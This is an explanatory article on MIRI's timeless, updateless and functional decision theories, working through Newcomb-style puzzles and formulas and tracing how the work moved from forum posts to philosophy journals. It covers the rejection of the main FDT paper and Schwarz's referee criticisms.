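# MIRI's Decision Theory in Academic Philosophy Journals: The Publication Record

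## What are timeless and functional decision theory, and what does a philosophy journal ask of a paper?

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent chooses among available acts, given her beliefs and desires. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a recent proposal in that field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a private non-profit in Berkeley, California, as the successor to Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (TDT). Most of the early work appeared in online posts and technical reports, not in academic philosophy journals. One such journal later rejected the main paper on FDT, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published a companion article, "Cheating Death in Damascus", in 2020.

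### Newcomb's problem

Both theories grew out of a dispute over a single puzzle. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, credits the physicist William Newcomb with inventing it and the philosopher Robert Nozick with introducing it to the field in 1969. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent faces a clear box, A, that contains $1,000 and an opaque box, B, that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, whose past predictions were right 99% of the time, has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing").

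Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, so the probability of a full box given that act is 0.99. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is evidence of an empty box, and its value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum in one passage, but their own probability gives $990,000, the figure they use later.)

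Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The predictor has gone, and the agent can no longer change what is in box B. Write *p* for the probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so CDT agents tend to get $1,000 while EDT agents tend to get $1,000,000.

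Causal decision theorists know this and are mostly unmoved. They usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational person who misses the reward has made no mistake.

### Four more cases

The smoking lesion problem is the standard case against EDT, which might look like the better theory if Newcomb's problem were the only test. In this problem, smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion causes people to love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal cancer, which people without the lesion get only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Refraining would not protect her from cancer, so a CDT agent smokes, but a simple EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

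Yudkowsky's 2010 report replaces the cigarettes with chewing gum, because real smoking causes cancer and readers find that hard to put aside. In this version, a gene makes people chew gum and die of throat abscesses. The gum itself cuts the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her exact psychological duplicate are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent defects, her twin does the same, and they get $1,000 each.

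In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see into box B before choosing. The predictor has put $1 million in it only if she expects the agent to take box B alone on seeing both boxes full. EDT and CDT agents who see the million take both boxes, because taking the extra $1,000 neither indicates nor causes the loss of the million.

The remaining case is Blackmail. Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed the FDT paper, describes it in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion and could demand hush money. If Donald refuses and exposes her as a blackmailer, both suffer, and he suffers more than he would by paying. Stormy foresees that he will pay, so she makes the demand. If she had foreseen a refusal, she would have left him alone. Yudkowsky and Soares give a mechanical version in which the victim must choose between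 paying $1,000 and a leak that costs both parties $1,000,000.

According to Schwarz, decision theorists commonly accept that a person would be better off irrational in some situations. Donald would do better if he were known to lash out, but that gives a sensible Donald no reason to lash out. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the same cases. They think that if agents who choose in a certain way reliably get more of what they want, then philosophers are wrong about which act is rational.

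### Subjunctive dependence

To defend that view, they need a rule that recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but smoking in the lesion problem. Many philosophers had thought the two problems shared a structure, in which some background process settles whether the agent gets the $1,000,000 and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares call two physical systems "subjunctively dependent" when their behaviour depends on the same mathematical function. In their example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, because both depend on the same sum, even though no signal passes between them. The systems need no common history, since a calculator built by aliens at the far end of the universe would also show 7336. Ordinary causal dependence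 is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different. A coincidental match does not count as subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one.

On this account the predictor is like the other calculator. She has built some model of how the agent decides, so her forecast and the agent's act both depend on the same decision procedure, whereas a lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning. Yudkowsky argues in his 2010 report that even a causal decision theorist should see a difference between the two cases. A CDT agent who is offered the chance, well in advance, to bind herself to one-boxing will accept, because the binding causes the predictor to fill the box. She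 will decline an offer to bind herself against smoking, because that does nothing about the lesion.

### The formula

FDT is the view that an agent should ask which output of her decision function would yield the best outcome. Its formal statement starts from an expected-utility formula that it shares with both rivals:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

EU(a) is the expected utility of an act *a*. Σⱼ means summing over all possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on. U(oⱼ) measures how much the agent values outcome oⱼ, and *x* is everything she has observed so far. P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability that oⱼ would occur in the hypothetical scenario where she does *a* after observing *x*. She calculates EU(a) for each act and picks the act with the highest expected utility.

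The whole disagreement is about the hooked arrow, that is, about how to build the hypothetical scenario. An EDT agent uses ordinary conditional probability: how likely is oⱼ, given *x* and given that I do *a*? A CDT agent uses an operation called "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. She draws a graph of what causes what, sets her act to *a* by fiat, and recalculates only the things downstream of the act. An FDT agent performs the same surgery at a different spot:

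FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probability distribution over how the world might be, and G is a graph of which things depend on which, logically or causally. V is the utility of the outcome and E its expected value. "Argmaxₐ" means "the act *a* for which what follows is largest". The second FDT(P, G, x), inside the brackets, names a variable in the agent's own model of the world, "whatever this decision procedure outputs on these inputs", and the "do" sets that variable to *a*. This self-reference is harmless because an agent can have a name for a quantity without yet knowing its value.

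In Newcomb's problem, setting the variable to "one box" changes both the agent's act and the predictor's forecast, since both depend on it. The probability of a full box becomes 0.99, and the expected payoffs are the same as for EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. In the lesion problem, setting the variable does not change the probability of having the lesion, so the FDT agent smokes.

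When the boxes are transparent, a CDT or EDT agent who sees a full box updates on that observation before deciding. An FDT agent uses the observation only to select which variable to set, namely the output of her procedure on the input "I see a full box". She then asks what the world would be like if that output were different, and in most such worlds she would never have seen a full box. If *q* is the probability that she takes both boxes on finding box B empty, one-boxing on a full box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000. When *q* is 1, these come to $990,010 and $11,000. So she leaves the $1,000 even though she can see the million, and for a similar reason she refuses to pay a blackmailer even after receiving the letter.

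| Case | EDT agent | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | refrains | smokes | smokes |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Transparent boxes, both full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Blackmail | pays | pays | refuses |

The EDT column covers the simple form of the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge more elaborate versions in which an EDT agent smokes but also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

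### Counterpossibles

In the "do" step of FDT, the agent compares her options by supposing each output of her decision function in turn. All but one of these suppositions are impossible, because a mathematical function has exactly one output for a given input. If her function outputs "one box" in Newcomb's problem, it does so as necessarily as 6288 and 1048 make 7336, and there is no possible world where it outputs "both boxes" on that input. Philosophers call a supposition about what would be so if something impossible were true a counterpossible. An everyday counterfactual ("if I had caught the earlier train") is much less demanding, because it requires only a consistent world with some different facts. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of "Cheating Death in Damascus", compares reasoning about counterpossibles to imagining how the world would look if a different number were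 the largest in the set {1, 2, 3}.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They want an operation that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities on the supposition that it is true, but they do not know how to define one. They instead give the agent the graph G ready-made, and they describe working out such a graph from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. In their defense, they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, some of which must be false and therefore impossible, and that ordinary people can think about how others predict them. This is decent evidence that usable rules of thumb exist, but it does not supply the probabilities that the formula needs.

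### How TDT, UDT and FDT differ

TDT, which Yudkowsky made public in 2009 and wrote up in 2010, already has the central idea that an agent chooses as if fixing the output of the computation she runs, but she first updates her beliefs on what she has observed. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, dropped that step. The result became updateless decision theory (UDT), on which an agent follows the policy that looks best before she takes her observations into account. The two theories give different answers in Dai's example, counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100; on tails it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. A TDT agent reasons that she can no longer get the $10,000 and keeps her money. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was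 worth $4,950 on average, if the predictor never errs. An FDT agent also pays, and MIRI describes conditioning on observations as TDT's mistake. riceissa (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, knew of no problem on which Dai's original theory and the act-by-act form of FDT give different answers. However, FDT uses Pearl-style graphs, while Dai prefers to condition directly on logical statements. MIRI also meant FDT to carry fewer philosophical commitments than Dai's theory and to be easier to explain.

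### How a journal handles a submission

Ease of explanation matters if the audience is a journal's referees, the experts who assess a submitted paper in a written report (a referee report) for the editors. The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science (BJPS) publishes its procedure. Staff check that the manuscript doesn't identify its authors and is no longer than 24 pages. The chief editors each read it and discuss it at a fortnightly meeting. They reject many papers at this stage (a "desk rejection"), and the author usually hears after about two weeks, without a report. An associate editor handles the remaining papers and looks for at least two referees for each, which can take twenty or more invitations. Referees agree to report within four weeks, but the journal can't enforce this. The associate editor then makes a recommendation and the chief editors decide, sometimes after asking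 for a further referee.

BJPS uses "triple-anonymous" review, in which authors and referees do not know each other's names and the editors do not know the author's. Authors may still post a preprint, a public copy of a paper that no journal has yet accepted, but BJPS warns that this makes it harder to find qualified referees who do not know who wrote the paper. That difficulty was bound to be severe for a theory that had circulated online under Yudkowsky's name.

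Instead of accepting or rejecting a paper, editors can answer with "revise and resubmit", which invites a changed version that must then satisfy the referees. At the top journals almost every published paper has passed through this stage. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), the philosopher Brian Weatherson estimated that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted about 90% of its revise-and-resubmits the year before.

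Schwarz puts acceptance rates at highly ranked philosophy journals under 5%, and the available figures are lower still. *The Journal of Philosophy* prints about thirty papers a year, none longer than 12,000 words. Between March and May 2024 it received 238 submissions and accepted four, and it gave its acceptance rate as 1.6%. Of the 403 papers that arrived in the first half of 2025, the editors had desk-rejected 192 by July 1, rejected 63 with comments, invited nine revisions and accepted one. Daily Nous later cautioned that the single acceptance makes the journal look more selective than it is, because the count leaves out papers submitted in 2024 and accepted in 2025, and 108 papers were still under review. Space is short enough that the journal closed to new submissions in January 2026 to work through a backlog of accepted papers. With acceptance rates this low, a rejection alone is weak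 evidence that a paper is bad. *The Journal of Philosophy* also won't reconsider a rejected paper, however heavily revised, unless the editors invite its resubmission.

Schwarz lists four standards that referees look for. A paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, support its main claims with coherent arguments, and explain accurately how it relates to the existing literature, so that a specialist can tell what is new in it and what others have already proposed or answered. He doesn't require a paper to persuade the referee. He says that published papers rarely convince him, and he keeps his reasons for thinking FDT mistaken separate from his reasons for not recommending the paper.

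## How did the theory move from online posts to papers?

In the summer of 2009, users of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality, were already arguing about timeless decision theory, although Yudkowsky had published no account of it. On 13 August, Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* there, which opened by remarking that there seemed to be "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing soon. One reader asked under the post how anyone was supposed to make sense of references to unpublished material. Another user, in a comment headed *What’s the difference between an real artist and a poseur?*, called the theory "vaporware" and added that an advance nobody has written down might as well not exist.

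### Two posts in August 2009

Dai asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm, which receives an input (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output. The physical universe is a larger program that calls this algorithm as a subroutine. For each possible output, the algorithm estimates how the larger program would run, then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

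The algorithm never updates its beliefs on its input, but Dai argued that it can still learn from experience, using the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI must state the probability of red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best policy to fix in advance is to answer with the number of red balls left divided by the total number left, which is the same answer an agent would give if it updated after every draw. Dai left two large gaps by assuming a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for logical claims and assuming that someone could translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

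Yudkowsky replied six days later with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Dai had asked why he never mentioned that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the result of a known calculation. Yudkowsky's argument starts from an early version of the two calculators, here on Mars and Venus. Suppose an observer knows the exact initial state of each calculator but hasn't done the calculation. On a standard causal graph, seeing one display should give the observer no new information about the other, because the observer already knows everything upstream of both. But it does give new information. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs an extra node for the unknown result, with both displays downstream of it. An agent's own decision gets a node of the same kind, and the post includes a one-line formula close to the one FDT later used.

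He thought this would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. One problem he left open was how to draw the graph when computations reason about each other without simulating each other exactly. A commenter used this problem to construct a counterexample. Someone must submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma against TDT programs, which can read the submission but don't know which opponent they face. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each and mutual defection pays 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the submission is a CDT program, and a TDT program has even odds of facing it or another TDT program. The TDT program expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates and the CDT program gets 6. A TDT submission would have got 5, so even a believer in TDT should submit CDT. Yudkowsky replied that he had made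 his claim only for problems where the payoff depends on what the agent decides, whereas these opponents respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs, but he conceded that the dilemma was interesting.

He wrote that a proper exposition would take a "mini-book", which he would end by chiding philosophers who had decided that the rational course of action systematically loses. He doubted that writing it was the best use of his time.

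### The 2010 report

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, published Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* as a report of more than a hundred pages. Yudkowsky engages with philosophers much more in it than in the post. Nozick had asked in 1969 what difference between Newcomb's problem and cases like the smoking lesion could justify treating them differently, and Yudkowsky thought later writers had often neglected the question. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had said in passing in 1978 that the problems have the same structure. The argument about binding oneself in advance is Yudkowsky's preliminary answer to Gibbard and Harper. He also cites Andy Egan, who in 2007 listed what he took to be fatal problems for both CDT and EDT and hoped for some third theory.

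In the report, Yudkowsky proposes a kind of causal graph and a decision procedure built on it. The graphs, called "timeless decision diagrams," have added nodes for the results of computations. A reader can accept them as a better picture of the world without accepting the decision procedure. Yudkowsky also argues that CDT and EDT agents who could rewrite themselves would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems.

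Some of the puzzles he collects raise a new problem for CDT. In one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the predictor either has already filled box B or left it empty, or will do so after watching the agent choose. A second predictor, who has never been wrong, announces that either the agent will take both boxes and the first predictor will act afterward, or the agent will take only box B and the first predictor has already acted. If a CDT agent expects to take both boxes, she should take only box B, because taking both would cause it to be empty. If she expects to take only box B, she should take both, because her choice can't affect the contents. An EDT agent takes only box B.

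Yudkowsky's manuscript kept the informal tone of the forum. In it, causal decision theorists "grit their teeth and go on struggling for tenure" while their rivals go on Caribbean holidays. The manuscript was also still rough when it reached readers. One early reader complained in a comment that Yudkowsky promised a formal presentation of the algorithm but never gave one, and that the text stopped at the note "This manuscript was cut off here".

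### The argument over papers

Before the institute was renamed MIRI, forum users argued over whether it should write papers. The debate covered its whole research programme on safe AI, including decision theory. One critic thought papers were a terrible medium because almost all of the real discussion took place on forums, on mailing lists and in person. The critic also complained that journals were slow and that academia rewarded conformity and forced people into awkward wording. The critic couldn't recall ever being convinced by an informal philosophical argument in a paper, and had just heard from a graduate student about a publication that took hundreds of hours over a year.

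A member of the institute's staff agreed that the ideas did not originate in papers, and did not at first think to list original research among the reasons for writing them. The case for papers was mostly that they would reach people. Famous scientists receive a steady stream of grand theories from strangers, and peer review helps filter these with little effort. Papers also force an author to write clearly and connect the work to existing literature, whereas paragraphs in online debates were often ambiguous and lacked references. Another participant pointed out that an idea only has to enter the academic literature once, because it can then survive there on its own.

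The same staff member said that Yudkowsky found this kind of writing very difficult and that his papers still read like long blog posts with few citations. If a journal wanted thirty hours of revisions that the institute thought didn't improve a paper, the institute would not bother with that journal. That policy is reasonable for an organisation whose researchers don't need publications to keep their jobs, but it is a poor fit for the top philosophy journals, which put papers through rounds of revise and resubmit.

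### "Toward Idealized Decision Theory"

The next write-up, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), was for readers in AI. It expanded a paper accepted by the AGI-2015 conference on artificial general intelligence. The long version began as a MIRI technical report, and Soares and Fallenstein posted it as a preprint in July 2015. They wanted to define the best decision formally, so that designers of a powerful AI system would know what its rules of thumb were meant to approximate.

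Soares and Fallenstein use a case they call Retro Blackmail to argue that a capable AI system running CDT would not fully repair its own decision theory. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident of payment. After the code is copied but before the researcher decides, the system can rewrite itself so that it would never pay. A CDT system declines, because the researcher's forecast is based on the old copy, which nothing the system does now can causally affect. If the system is sure that the copy would also decline the rewrite, it expects to be blackmailed either way, and refusing would then cost $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite.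 More generally, a CDT agent that redesigns itself will do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the redesign but will still do badly in those that began before it.

They present UDT as a combination of two ideas. The first is choosing whole policies, which they credit to Dai but trace back to the philosopher David Gauthier, noting a similar proposal by Christopher Meacham. The second is TDT's central idea, which they say Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn discovered independently. This is better scholarship than the forum had offered, and it makes the theory look less isolated.

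Soares and Fallenstein then try to formalize UDT in two ways. One version uses graphs, but it is incomplete because nobody knows how to construct them. The other uses an algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each policy for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that adopting the policy implies the outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds one. In Retro Blackmail, the best outcome is no blackmail. There is a proof that refusing to pay implies this outcome but no proof that paying does, so the algorithm refuses.

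The trouble is that a false supposition implies everything. For example, a trivial program might always output "low", even though "medium" would pay more and "high" would pay the most. One can prove that this program never outputs "medium", and therefore also that if it did, it would get the best payoff. The proof search can therefore wrongly name "medium" as the program's best policy. Here the problem of counterpossibles causes a specific error in a specific algorithm. The error disappears when the algorithm evaluates itself, because if it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it would choose that policy, which is a contradiction.

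UDT can also fail without false suppositions. Suppose two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives her own number in dollars if the sum is at most 10. A human playing against a UDT agent has heard that it is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that better prediction could leave an agent worse off, and they said that no fully satisfactory formalization existed.

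### What passed peer review

MIRI had refereed work by then. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, cites papers by its researchers at conferences on theorem proving, logic and uncertainty in AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some recent MIRI papers on logic and prediction. One reviewer found gaps in a central proof, which MIRI then filled with clarifications. The same reviewer thought an existing framework would have worked. Soares defended the unusual framework but admitted the notation was stranger than it needed to be, because "we aren't natives to this subfield."

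Soares thought MIRI had the most to add on questions that did not suit established methods, which are often "an awkward fit for academia", and he counted the 2015 decision theory paper among the results of that strategy. In an email that Soares appended, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the techniques that would eventually make AI safe to have cores so simple that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He may be right that referees undervalue simple ideas, but the belief is also convenient because it explains lukewarm reviews in advance.

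The refereed result closest to FDT concerns programs that read each other's code before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two versions with trivially different code defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate and otherwise defects. As long as its proofs are sound, no opponent can exploit it. When two FairBots meet, each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and it seems they could equally well both cooperate or both defect.

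Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate. It states that if a formal system proves "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", then the system proves the sentence itself. If the sentence "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and both would cooperate. The system can prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the sentence. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a version of the paper from a workshop at AAAI-14, an AI conference.

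FairBot in this form may search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues said that versions with a limit on proof length would also work. Critch (2016) worked out a general treatment in a preprint, which was published three years later in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (Critch 2019). The article proves a version of Löb’s theorem for proof systems with limited computing resources, and a second theorem on when agents that use such proofs will cooperate without being open to exploitation. It lists MIRI as Critch's affiliation.

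The two lines of work have a common origin. Barasz and colleagues say that philosophical alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired them, and they regard the game with exchanged code as analogous to Newcomb's problem. But Critch's theorems establish what certain programs will do, not that FDT is the right theory of rational choice, so a causal decision theorist can accept them all. If the opposing program will read my code, my choice of which code to submit causally affects what it does, so CDT itself can recommend submitting a program that cooperates. FairBot doesn't follow FDT either, since it doesn't calculate expected utilities or evaluate what would happen if its own function had a different output. The referees of a logic journal could judge whether the theorems were true and interesting without taking a view on whether one-boxing is rational. The published article cites the paper by Barasz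 and colleagues but none on TDT, UDT or FDT.

### A new name and two papers

The name "functional decision theory" became public in March 2017, when MIRI announced "Cheating Death in Damascus". Soares wrote the paper with Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. None of the earlier write-ups had an academic philosopher as an author. Soares and Levinstein presented the paper in May at the Formal Epistemology Workshop, a conference for philosophers and others who use formal methods.

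MIRI explained the new name in a footnote to the announcement. "UDT" had come to cover Dai's original proposal, a later revision, and various proof-based algorithms that were useful as toy models but that nobody recommended following. MIRI meant "FDT" to cover much of what these had in common. Its researchers left out of the definition their views on updatelessness and the probabilities of logical claims, which they thought were further from mainstream decision theory. In its April newsletter, MIRI called FDT "our general framework for thinking about rational choice and counterfactual reasoning". The change was partly substantive, since FDT corrects TDT's treatment of observations, but the footnote shows that MIRI was also considering what an outside audience would accept.

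The main paper, *Functional Decision Theory*, followed as a preprint in October 2017. MIRI (2017) announced it on 22 October as an "introductory paper", and a revised version appeared in May 2018. Soares and Fallenstein had opened with superintelligent machines, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares open with the dispute between CDT and EDT, a debate familiar to philosophers. They name Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier among those who had explored similar ideas. They also concede that philosophers had long known an agent could collect more than either CDT or EDT agents do, and claim as their own contribution a single simple rule for doing so. They borrow a representation theorem from the causal decision theorist James Joyce. Such a theorem proves that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising a given kind of expected utility. They also claim that FDT agents can form successful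 voting coalitions, never assign negative value to information, and do not need to bind themselves in advance.

When he published his referee report, Schwarz said that a journal had rejected this paper. *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted a revised version of "Cheating Death in Damascus" in 2019.

| Work | Year | Venue | Refereed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory* | 2009 | LessWrong | No |
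| Yudkowsky, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* | 2009 | LessWrong | No |
| Yudkowsky, *Timeless Decision Theory* | 2010 | Singularity Institute report | No |
| Barasz and colleagues, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* | 2014 | Preprint | No; a version appeared at an AAAI-14 workshop |
| Soares and Fallenstein, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* | 2015 | Preprint | No; AGI-2015 accepted a shorter version |
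| Soares and Levinstein, "Cheating Death in Damascus" | 2017 | Formal Epistemology Workshop | Not by a journal at this stage |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *Functional Decision Theory* | 2017, revised 2018 | Preprint | A journal rejected it |
| Critch, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* | 2019 | *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* | Yes |
| Levinstein and Soares, "Cheating Death in Damascus" (revised) | 2020 | *The Journal of Philosophy* | Yes |

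## What happened to the main paper at a journal, and what did the referee find unclear in the theory?

Schwarz's blog post is the only public account of the rejection. An unnamed philosophy journal had asked him to referee *Functional Decision Theory*, and Yudkowsky and Soares had already revised it once. He recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after the earlier round. Schwarz found that understandable, although he thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major changes.

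Schwarz doesn't normally publish his reports. He made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares are well known outside academia, and he wanted to explain why their theory has trouble gaining acceptance inside it. He thought the paper met only one of his four standards for publication, making a significant point. He denied that the editors had turned it down because its authors were outsiders. He mainly blamed the presentation, which he called "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be". In *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a LessWrong discussion of his post, one reader summed up the explanation by saying that the paper's writing and argument weren't good enough for a top journal.

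This account comes from one referee, who edited his report before posting it and left out several complaints about particular passages and notation. The other reports and the editors' letter are not public. The text he read may also differ from the preprint. He quotes a sentence about "fair" dilemmas that at least one version of the preprint words differently, though another of his quotations matches it exactly.

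There is no sign that another journal had published the paper by December 2026. MIRI's list of publications, which has entries from as late as 2025, gives journal details for Critch's article but only a preprint number for this one. The computer science bibliography dblp also lists the Yudkowsky and Soares paper only as a preprint. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which appeared in a philosophy journal in 2020, is a separate paper. When the philosopher William MacAskill later posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he still found little public discussion of the theory by academic decision theorists, so the referee report is worth reading for its arguments as well as for the editorial history.

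Three of Schwarz's six numbered complaints concern the paper's treatment of other theories and its claim that FDT agents do better. The other three are about FDT itself. He couldn't tell exactly what an FDT agent is meant to suppose, or how, and he doubted that a theorem about CDT also applies to her.

### "If I refused" and "if FDT recommended refusing"

Schwarz found that the paper gives two different instructions to an agent considering act *A*. In some passages, she should ask what would happen if she did *A*, and in others, what would happen if FDT recommended *A*. The general expected-utility formula fits the first question, because the act is on the left of its hooked arrow, but the formula specific to FDT fits the second, because there the agent sets the output of her decision function.

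If the question is about the act, FDT is a kind of CDT. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Howard Sobel and James Joyce all define an act's expected utility by what would happen if the agent chose it. Yudkowsky and Soares would then share this definition and disagree only about which "if" sentences are true. Schwarz asked them to say so if that was what they meant. He added that they could then object to the name "causal decision theory", as John Collins had in effect done, because on their view the relevant sentences don't track causes.

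Yudkowsky and Soares would also have to defend some strange sentences. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the agent can see that the million-dollar box is empty. It is a normal box, nothing she does can affect what is in it, and the predictor has made mistakes before. Schwarz says that by the normal rules of English, she would get an empty box if she took only that one, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say she would find a million dollars. Pointing out that one-boxers usually get rich doesn't help them, because the dispute is about what an English sentence means. Schwarz allows that another reading is possible if the predictor is very reliable. On this "backtracking" reading, which he credits to Terry Horgan, one reasons from the act back to what the predictor must have foreseen. But the ordinary reading remains available, and it becomes more natural as the predictor becomes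 less reliable.

The example depends on the setup. In the preprint, the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes, so an FDT agent who sees an empty box takes both. In Schwarz's version, the predictor forecasts whether the participant will one-box. His point still holds in the preprint's version, because an FDT agent who sees a million dollars would have to say that if she took both boxes, the full box in front of her would probably be empty.

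Blackmail shows that the question can't be about the act. In one version of their mechanical case, Yudkowsky and Soares give the blackmailer a 0.0009 chance of wrongly predicting that the victim will pay. If the victim's procedure is to pay, she always gets the demand and loses $1,000. If her procedure is to refuse, she gets the demand 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, which is an expected loss of $900. So the FDT agent refuses. (They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but the two losses are equal at 0.1%, so they presumably meant 0.11%.)

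She judges refusing by a hypothetical in which, with 99.91% probability, nobody blackmails her and so she refuses nothing. If the blackmailer never errs, she judges refusing entirely by situations in which she doesn't refuse. But "if she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true, so these situations are not what would happen if she refused.

Schwarz recommended dropping all claims about what would happen if the agent performed the act. She should evaluate act *A* in decision problem *D* by supposing that FDT outputs *A* in *D*. In the notation of the earlier formula, that gives:

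EU(A) = Σⱼ P((FDT outputs A in D) ↪ oⱼ) · U(oⱼ)

That looks like an easy revision, and Soares had already drawn the same distinction. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) is an edited exchange between him and an anonymous reader of "Cheating Death in Damascus". They discuss a case called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then writes to ask her for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and won't pay.

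Soares says that a homeowner holding the letter shouldn't think "if I pay I will have no termites", since paying has no effect on termites. She should compare what happens if her algorithm outputs "pay" with what happens if it outputs "refuse". Let *p* be the probability of termites. Her expected loss from termites is *p* × $1,000,000 either way. If her algorithm outputs "pay", she also loses $1,000 whenever she has no termites, which adds (1 − *p*) × $1,000. So she refuses. In this passage, Soares keeps the ordinary meaning of "if I pay" and compares the options only by supposing different outputs of the algorithm, as Schwarz would later recommend.

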